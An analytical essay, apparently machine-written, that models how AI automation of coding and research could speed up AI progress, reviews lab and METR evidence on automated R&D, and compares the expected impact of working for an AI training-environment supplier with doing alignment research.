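4. Some of those ideas raise algorithmic efficiency, which means that training a model to a given level of ability takes less computing power.
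5. The laboratory trains a more capable model on the chips it already has, and researchers use that model for the next round.

A round of this loop can take just months, since it doesn't depend on new factories or customers. But faster programming helps only while researchers have enough of the other inputs, such as chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If researchers write experiments twice as fast while the chips are already busy, the extra experiments have to wait.

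A shortage of good training data can also limit what better algorithms achieve. Mechanize's environments are a kind of training data. If data is the scarcest input, a good environment could make advanced AI arrive sooner even if no researcher used the model trained on it to write code.

AI research also requires judging which ideas are worth testing. Anthropic has compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. The models' judgement has improved, but making a single good decision is easier than choosing a line of research that may take a year to produce results.

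### If coding took no time

Under Amdahl's law in computer science, speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time. Anthropic has run into this limit. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code became the constraint, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

If coding takes a share p of research time and AI makes it s times as fast, research as a whole runs

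1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

times as fast. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time. Doubling its speed makes research 1.18 times as fast. If coding becomes free and everything else stays the same, research runs 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast, and no further improvement in coding can raise that figure.

The limit rises when AI takes over other tasks too. In the next table, coding and running experiments each take 30% of the time at first, while analysing results and choosing what to test each take 20%.

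| What AI changes | Time left | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| Coding takes no time | 70% | 1.43 times |
| Coding and analysis take no time | 50% | 2 times |
| Coding, analysis and choosing take no time | 30% | 3.3 times |
| The same, and experiments take half as long | 15% | 6.7 times |

Fully automating coding would speed up research more once AI does the other work. Alone, it would make research 43% faster. If AI already did the analysis and the choosing, research would run 1.67 times as fast as it does now, and automating coding would then double that to 3.3 times. An engineer who improves coding models today may therefore have a larger effect in a few years than she can see now, if her improvement lasts that long.

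The 43% gain depends on everything else staying the same. It could be larger if researchers switched to projects that need a lot of code and few chips, or smaller if they spent much of the saved time checking code that they didn't write.

### The dispute over a software-only takeoff

In a software-only takeoff, AI systems would improve their successors ever faster without more chips. Barnett told his critics on the EA Forum that he thought this unlikely. In his view, automating software engineering brings no enormous gain beyond its large and growing share of white-collar wages. He added that even if he expected a takeoff, he would still think the work good, for the same reasons he favours speeding up AI in general.

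One critic asked whether a takeoff was unlikely enough to risk everything on it not happening. Suppose a takeoff has a 10% chance, and an engineer's work brings advanced AI forward by one minute if there is no takeoff and by 20 minutes if there is one. The expected shift is 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 minutes, and more than two-thirds of that comes from the takeoff case. Someone who agrees with Barnett's forecast but fears faster progress therefore can't ignore a takeoff just because it probably won't happen.

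The founders' doubts come from the economics of research. In their interview with Patel, Besiroglu said that past discoveries make researchers more productive but also use up the easy ideas. He and his colleagues had estimated the balance between these effects for several kinds of software, including computer vision and language models. He said the estimates didn't settle whether automated researchers would produce ever faster growth or steady exponential growth, even assuming that progress needs only thought.

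He also argued that progress needs chips. Software and hardware had improved at similar rates for decades, and both sped up in the era of deep learning. New algorithms tend to come from laboratories with many chips, and several of the most important ones, including the transformer, were ways to use hardware better. Patel replied that two things can rise together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had initially beaten DeepMind with much less computing power.

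Erdil answered that each input can hold back the other. A badly run laboratory wastes its chips, so a better-run rival can overtake it with fewer. But that doesn't show what happens when thinking becomes thousands of times more plentiful and the number of chips hardly changes. He compared this to an army with excellent generals and only a hundred soldiers. He had made a similar point about mathematics in the podcast with Barnett about whether scientific AI would transform the economy. Technology may depend on mathematics, he said, but it probably has hundreds of other bottlenecks, so automating mathematics alone wouldn't lead to a large increase in inventions.

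Patel offered a survey as evidence that thought can largely replace computing power. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their computing power, and they said about a third as much as usual. If automated researchers think 30 times as fast but use the same chips, they have a thirtieth of the usual computing power for each hour of thought. If the survey answers are right, they would make about 30 × 1/3 = 10 times as much progress.

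Inputs that replace each other poorly give a very different result. Let L be the amount of research labour and E the computing power for experiments, both equal to 1 today, and let research effort be

R = 2 / (1/L + 1/E)

If labour rises to 30 and computing power stays at 1, research effort rises only to 1.94, and no amount of extra labour could take it past 2. The same formula implies that a researcher with a thirtieth of the computing power would make about a fifteenth of the usual progress, much less than the researchers in the survey expected. Either they were too optimistic or the formula makes progress depend too heavily on computing power.

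Erdil had a good reason to distrust the survey. A single researcher who loses most of her computing power can still learn from others who kept theirs, and nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry loses it. The survey is therefore weak evidence, but that doesn't strengthen the case for Erdil's own view. Besiroglu admitted that the data on this question is poor.

Patel also asked how likely a software-only takeoff would be if AGI did arrive in 2027. Besiroglu said the chance would be quite high, because there would have been little time to add computing power, so software must have made most of the difference. The founders' doubt about a takeoff therefore depends on their forecast that AGI is further off. An engineer who expects AGI within a couple of years can't rely on that doubt when she decides whether to help automate programming.

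### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. He and his colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines people, AI assistance and computing for experiments. The quantity e is the proportional rise in research effort when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and c measures how much a model's score on that index rises when algorithms improve.

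Cunningham and colleagues take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have tripled each year, so r is 1 and each doubling of efficiency requires a doubling of research effort. They put c at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points make AI useful enough to double research effort, which means each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

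Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't established that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, surveyed Anthropic staff reported a fourfold increase in productivity, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Spreading the fourfold increase over those 16 points gives ln(4)/16 = 0.087. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by only 48%.

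The gap between 9% and 15% depends heavily on estimates that vary widely. The paper also lists one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale of training, and another that it grew tenfold when all stages of development are included. The next table shows r × e × c for different rates of growth and gains in research speed, assuming research effort still triples each year. The loop sustains itself when the value is above 1.

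| Research speed after 16 points | Efficiency grows 2.5 times a year | 3 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the highest pair of estimates passes the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Programmers' time is also just one part of research effort, so making programmers four times as fast speeds up research by less than that.

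But 9% is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the last nine of the 16 points had produced the whole fourfold increase, each would have added about 15%, enough to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI isn't accelerating by itself now but could start to soon.

A loop below the threshold can still make advanced AI arrive considerably earlier. The series used for the investment feedback also applies here, so a loop with a value of 0.56 would eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without it (1/(1 − 0.56)). With a value of 0.28, they would improve about 1.4 times as fast.

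Acceleration could also stop soon after it begins. Suppose half of the computing power for training goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. However much AI improves the first process, the total computing power needed can fall by no more than 50%. Some improvements also have a ceiling, since a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to speed up in tasks that computers can check easily, such as mathematics and programming, before it speeds up in work as a whole. In that case, Mechanize's coding environments could speed up AI research well before they helped to automate most office jobs.

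### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that evidence from inside the companies is needed. Anthropic published some of this evidence in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its index of automated research uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Claude "leads" a task at AL4, doing most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached AL5.

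Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and sorting them into 542 categories of varying detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. A model may misjudge how much of the work was its own, and using a second model wouldn't correct a bias that both share.

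Even an accurate index would measure who does the work rather than how fast research goes. If the 26% of tasks that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would run 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be smaller, because people still supervise those tasks, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the others.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This is evidence against a takeoff already under way. But the finding is compatible with research running 1.4 or even 1.8 times as fast, and so with coding now taking almost no time.

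Help Net Security reported in the same month that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The figure excludes failed tasks, so it probably understates how much the agents depend on people. It also doesn't show how long the help took, and a researcher who saves six hours by spending ten minutes correcting an agent still gains a lot of time.

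Outside reviewers have found such evidence hard to interpret. METR (2026) thought that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

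METR had seen extensive private data by then, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. More openness would help outsiders but might not give them a clear answer.

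Field evidence from ordinary software work suggests that counts of coding activity mislead because activity can grow much more than finished output. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a program) with AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. If these two figures described the same programmers, Amdahl's law would imply that coding was about 36% of the work behind a release. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but their research has almost certainly not sped up nearly as much.

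Alignment researchers use the same coding models as capabilities researchers. If AI makes both kinds of research 1.43 times as fast, both groups finish ten months' work in seven. Legislators and others whose work AI doesn't speed up then have three fewer months to do theirs. The gain for alignment also depends on what laboratories use their models for. In one week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research computing to safety. Safety's share of the computing used by AI-driven research was about 12%.

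### An outside supplier's share

Laboratories write many of their own environments, and coding models also improve because of larger training runs and better algorithms. A supplier can therefore claim only a small part of any gain. As an invented example, suppose a year's improvement in coding models makes AI research 10% faster, and that:

- half of the improvement comes from training in environments;
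- outside suppliers provide a third of those environments;
- one company makes a tenth of what the suppliers sell;
- a fifth of its output is additional, because rivals would have supplied the rest.

The company then speeds up research by 10% × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/10 × 1/5, or one part in 3,000. Over a year, that brings the research forward by about three hours.

Dividing the credit this way is convenient but not quite right. Training needs both chips and environments, so the whole gain could be credited to either. A safer estimate starts from what a laboratory would do without this one supplier. If its own engineers would write equally good tasks, the laboratory would lose the other work they would have done in that time. This loss may be large when the engineers are excellent researchers and small when the laboratory can hire more people to write tasks.

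The effect also depends on the task. An environment that teaches a model to speed up a training run helps AI research directly, while one that teaches it to repair a shop's website helps only if the skill carries over. Laboratories know their own research code best and have good reason not to share it with a company that also serves their rivals, so they probably write a larger share of the tasks closest to AI research themselves than of other tasks. A supplier's share of the research feedback would then be smaller than its share of the market.

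### Measurements that would settle the matter

Cunningham and colleagues list data that laboratories could publish, and suggest several experiments. The most useful for this dispute would be:

- **Algorithmic efficiency since 2024.** If laboratories disclosed how much computing power they used to train each model, economists could narrow the range between 2.5 and 10 times a year.
- **Spending on research.** Separate figures for staff, data, experiments and the running of AI assistants would show how fast research effort is growing and which input is scarce.
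- **The gain from a better model.** A laboratory could give its newest model to some research teams at random and the previous one to others, then compare finished research. Lines of code wouldn't do.
- **Whether labour can replace chips.** Teams could receive random amounts of each. Since this would be expensive, laboratories could first ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

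Besiroglu told Patel that some labs already give their training teams different numbers of people and chips, but haven't published the results. He doubted that the results would settle the question, because a lab rarely gives a team thirty times the usual staff and no extra chips. Automated researchers may soon create that imbalance, and labs could then see whether progress speeds up or the queue for chips gets longer.

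None of these measurements would isolate a supplier's contribution. To do that, a laboratory would have to train the same model twice, once with the supplier's environments and once with whatever it would otherwise have used, and give the two versions to comparable research teams. Mechanize doesn't train models, so only its customers could run this test.

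## A worked comparison of the two jobs

A hypothetical researcher early in her career has two job offers, one to work as an engineer at a company that sells training environments and one to do alignment research paid for by a charity. Either job would last about three and a half years. Most of the numbers in her calculation are illustrative, and other reasonable numbers could lead to the opposite answer, but working through them shows which ones matter.

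### The automation job

This example assumes that the company employs 50 people and that its products lead to a lasting $1 billion increase in annual AI spending, which would otherwise be $725 billion. That increase is generous for a firm of this size, since investors valued Mechanize at half that amount in April 2026. If spending grows by 77% a year and all progress depends on it, the formula for the shift in date implies that the company brings advanced AI forward by about 21 hours, or 25 minutes per employee. If other applicants or rival suppliers would have done 70% of an employee's work anyway, she brings it forward by 7.6 minutes.

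At 60 million deaths a year, about 870 people die in 7.6 minutes. She would save them all only if advanced AI ended every death on the day it arrived, so 870 is an upper bound. Now suppose that getting AI a year earlier raises the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point. A year's speedup then causes 82 million expected deaths, and her 7.6 minutes cause about 1,200. On balance, she causes about 320 expected deaths.

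The gain and the loss cancel out at about 0.7 points, as they do for a whole year's speedup. Her replaceability, the size of the company and the growth of AI spending therefore change the size of her impact, but not whether it is good or harmful. The number of deaths that AI prevents can change that. If AI prevents 40 million deaths a year instead of 60 million, her minutes of speedup save 580 people and the break-even falls to about half a point.

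### What the alignment job has to achieve

To save 870 of 8.2 billion people in expectation, the researcher must lower the chance that everyone dies by about one in ten million more than laboratories and other applicants would have without her. If they would have done 70% of her work anyway, the research itself has to lower the risk by about one in 2.8 million.

Nobody can measure an effect that small. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews nine ways to judge such spending and dismisses randomised trials as impossible. It recommends estimating intermediate outputs and checking whether the final figure is plausible. For an alignment researcher, an intermediate output might be a test for hidden misbehaviour that three laboratories adopt. A funder can observe the adoption but still has to guess how much the test lowers the risk.

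Published guesses vary enormously. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a pessimistic case in which 10,000 researchers work for 20 years for a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point. Each researcher then lowers it by one in 2 billion a year. In the best-guess case, 2,500 researchers work for five years for a 50% chance of lowering it by five points, or one in 500,000 per researcher per year. Over three and a half years, the pessimistic figure falls short of one in ten million by a factor of about 60, and the best guess exceeds it by a similar factor. These figures are averages for the whole field, and one more researcher will probably add less than the average if her colleagues have already taken the most promising projects.

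*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, allows for these diminishing returns. It assumes that each doubling of all the research ever done cuts the risk by 5% of its current level, the low end of a range one forum commenter suggested. A new graduate who works for 3.6 years counts as 1.7 years of an average researcher's time, compared with about 15,000 years for the field so far. The graduate adds log₂(1 + 1.7/15,000), or 0.00016, of a doubling, which cuts the risk by about one part in 120,000. The student guesses that 30% of this reduction would not have happened without the graduate, which leaves one part in 400,000. If the total risk is 5%, the graduate lowers the chance that everyone dies by one in 8 million, slightly more than she needs to match the upper bound for the automation job.

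The student's default for the total risk was 0.75%, supposedly from the forecasting group Samotsvety. One of its members pointed out that the group had estimated 25%. Correcting the figure raises the estimated reduction in risk from one in 54 million to one in 1.6 million, which is enough to change which job looks better. The student left the post up with a warning that other numbers were probably wrong too. The post's headline result, that the career is worth $5.1 million a year in donations to global health charities, also depends on counting 90 billion people, most of whom are not yet born.

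*How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021) asked how much it would be reasonable for donors to pay to lower existential risk (the risk of extinction or another permanent disaster) by 0.01 percentage points. Most of the answers were between $100 million and $1 billion. If the charity spends $1 million on the researcher's post, including overheads, those prices correspond to lowering the risk by between one in ten million and one in a million.

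These prices aren't independent evidence that money can buy such reductions. One respondent assumed how good a certain fund's grants were and worked backwards to a range of $34 million to $340 million, a method the respondent called wrong. Another figure, $20 billion, came from a grantmaker's remarks about pandemic research, which readers explained were a deliberately cautious minimum. When asked about paying $100,000 for a reduction of 0.00001% (one in ten million), the thread's author was willing in principle but didn't know how anyone could get a robust estimate of an effect that small.

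Economic models don't fill this gap either. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on the risk can be justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. But this result depends on how effective the spending is, which is what the researcher needs to know.

### The comparison under each position

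The next table applies the student's 5% per doubling to all three positions on the choice. The other inputs are invented to represent each position. The last two columns give the expected number of lives saved or lost, counting only people alive today. The third position has two rows because it separates alignment work that companies want from work that they neglect.

| Position | Total risk | Risk added by a year's speedup | Automation work that is additional | Alignment work that is additional | Automation job | Alignment job |
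|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation should come sooner | 0.5% | None | 30% | 30% | +870 | +100 |
| Nobody should add speed | 20% | 1 point | 30% | 30% | −320 | +4,000 |
| Do what is underfunded: work companies want | 5% | 0.5 points | 10% | 5% | +90 | +170 |
| Do what is underfunded: work companies neglect | 5% | 0.5 points | 10% | 60% | +90 | +2,000 |

Under the third position, choosing the right alignment project matters more than choosing alignment over automation. The neglected project saves about twelve times as many lives as the one companies want, which saves only about twice as many as the automation job.

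The first row shows that someone can reject the automation job without believing that speed is dangerous. Even if a year's speedup adds no risk, the alignment job is the better choice when the total risk exceeds about 4.3%. The estimates the student cites fall on both sides of that figure. Published AI researchers gave a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. In a separate tournament, experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%.

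### Changing one input at a time

In the central case, the total risk is 5%, each year of speedup adds half a percentage point of risk, and 30% of the work in either job is additional. The automation job then saves about 280 lives and the alignment job about 1,000. Each row of the next table changes only one of these assumptions.

| Change | Automation job | Alignment job | Does automation come out ahead? |
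|---|---|---|---|
| None | +280 | +1,000 | No |
| All of the engineer's work is additional | +920 | +1,000 | No |
| Research feedback adds 13 minutes | +730 | +1,000 | No |
| AI spending grows by 10% a year, not 77% | +1,650 | +1,000 | Yes |
| A year's speedup adds no risk | +870 | +1,000 | No |
| A year's speedup adds 1 point | −320 | +1,000 | No |
| Total risk is 1% | +280 | +200 | Yes |
| Only 5% of the alignment work is additional | +280 | +170 | Yes |
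| Alignment work has a 40% chance of doing equal harm | +280 | +200 | Yes |
| 90 billion people are at stake | −5,700 | +11,000 | No |

Even if nobody could replace the engineer, the alignment job would still be better by a small margin. Her replaceability matters more in combination with other changes. If she is irreplaceable and also right that speed adds no risk, she saves 2,900 lives, nearly three times as many as the alignment researcher.

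The 13 minutes of research feedback come from the hypothetical supplier that brings AI research forward by three hours a year. Over three and a half years, that is about 13 minutes for each of its 50 employees. The feedback would have to add about 20 minutes to reverse the answer. An engineer who writes unusually good tasks for AI research itself could plausibly add that much, but if a year's speedup adds more than 0.7 points of risk, every extra minute makes her job's impact worse.

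Slow growth in spending also reverses the answer, though 1,650 is far too high if a shortage of chips is what slows it.

The estimate for the alignment job depends most on how much of the work is additional and whether it reduces risk at all. The job falls behind if less than about 8% of the work is additional, which is plausible for work that makes a chatbot more reliable. Several readers of the student's post thought it mainly left out the chance of doing harm. One blamed past safety research for making AI easier to sell, and advised people to stay out of the field unless they could explain how earlier work had done harm and how they would avoid repeating it. The student suggested a model in which research has a 90% chance of lowering the risk and a 10% chance of raising it by the same amount. That reduces the estimate from 1,000 lives to 800, and the alignment job falls behind if her confidence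 that the work helps drops below about 64%.

Giving weight to future people increases the alignment job's lead in the central case, but it matters most under the founders' assumptions. With 90 billion people at stake, the alignment job in the first row of the earlier table saves 1,100 lives instead of 100, and overtakes the automation job's 870. Barnett would object that AI systems could carry on civilisation without us. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* argues that, among people with less extreme starting positions, most disagreement over results like these comes from how much they think extra work lowers the risk, and less from whether future people count. The central case is consistent with this, since the alignment job comes out ahead whether or not future people count.

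### Donations and personal fit

The engineer could also donate $100,000 of her salary each year to alignment research, for a total of $360,000 over 3.6 years. Her donations would save about 300 lives in expectation at the $1 billion end of the donors' range, and about 3,000 at the $100 million end. In the central case, taking the automation job and donating beats doing alignment research herself if it costs less than about $400 million in donations to lower the risk by 0.01 points.

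If a year's speedup adds a full point of risk, her donations, at $1 billion per 0.01 points, don't quite make up for the 320 lives lost through her work. Experts disagree about taking such jobs. One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* thought that people in effective altruism generally worry too much about speeding up capabilities. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* warns that some roles at these companies may be extremely harmful, and advises people who take one to be willing to leave if they come to think theirs is.

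Whether labour or money is more useful depends partly on when advanced AI arrives. Forethought thinks that experienced people who can start at once have the most influence if AI research becomes fully automated by about 2027, because there will be little time to train anyone else. Donors have more influence if full automation takes until about 2035, since new organisations will have had time to grow and use large sums.

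A researcher's fit for a job affects her impact by changing how much more she produces than the person she displaces. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* shows that this gap depends on how talent is distributed. Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten posts, and the average applicant would produce one unit of useful research. If talent follows an exponential distribution, in which outstanding people are rare but not extremely far ahead, the ten hires produce about 5.6 units each. The best rejected applicant would have produced 4.6, so a typical hire adds only one unit, or 18% of her output.

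If talent instead follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, a few people are far better than everyone else. The average hire then produces 9.9 units and the best rejected applicant 4.9, so about half of the average hire's output is additional. Nobody knows which distribution is closer to the truth. Both calculations also assume that the charity can tell who is best, which is optimistic when the research may take years to prove useful.

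### Very small chances of very large effects

The 1,000 lives expected from the alignment job represent a one in 8 million chance of saving everyone alive. In all likelihood, the researcher's work will make no difference to whether humanity survives. If she took the automation job and gave her $360,000 to global health charities that save a life for about $4,000, she would save about 90 people, and she could be fairly sure of saving most of them.

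She might decide to ignore any chance as small as one in 8 million. But then she also has to ignore the danger of the automation job, because in the central case her 7.6 minutes raise the chance that everyone dies by only one in 14 million. That would leave only the 870 lives saved by earlier AI, so the automation job would be the better choice whatever she believed about the risk. If thousands of engineers reasoned this way, however, they would together add a much larger risk that none of them had counted, just as Glover's bandits together do serious harm although each one's share is tiny.

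Taking every estimate at face value is no better. Suppose she estimates that she would reduce the risk by one in 100,000, but thinks the true figure could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller. If the logarithm of her effect follows a bell curve, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 100, her average effect is about 0.4. That would mean expecting one beginner to remove 40 percentage points of risk, which is absurd. The average is this high almost entirely because of a few enormous values, each very unlikely.

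She can guard against this by combining the calculation with what she believed beforehand. Say she previously thought that a researcher's typical effect was one in 100 million, give or take a factor of ten. In powers of ten, that belief is −8 with a standard deviation of 1, and the new estimate is −5 with a standard deviation of 2. Each counts in proportion to one over its squared deviation, so the combined figure is

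[(−8 × 1) + (−5 × ¼)] / (1 + ¼) = −7.4

or about one in 25 million. That is too small to match the 870 lives. But the average over the remaining uncertainty is still about one in 3 million, more than enough to match them. Even after the correction, her choice depends on how far she trusts the small chance that she will have a very large effect.

Larger stakes make the problem worse. With Bostrom's 10²³ future lives, a chance of one in 10²⁰ would be worth 1,000 lives, more than the automation job. Nobody can tell a chance that small from zero, or from an equally small chance that the work does harm. With stakes that large, almost any project will have a high expected value if its supporters can describe some way it might save the world.

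Being cautious about risk doesn't necessarily favour preventing extinction either. *Longtermism, risk, and extinction* discusses an argument that some people who give extra weight to the worst outcomes should prefer to hasten extinction, because a long future full of suffering would be worse than no future. In a forum discussion of the paper, a commenter replied that a utilitarian who cares only about total happiness has no reason in principle to adopt other people's attitudes to risk.

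An estimate of a small chance is easier to trust when it is one person's share of a larger effort. If a thousand researchers together have a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe, the average share is one in 100,000, and people can debate the 1% based on what the field has achieved. A researcher who works alone on a theory that nobody else can assess has no such figure to check her estimate against.
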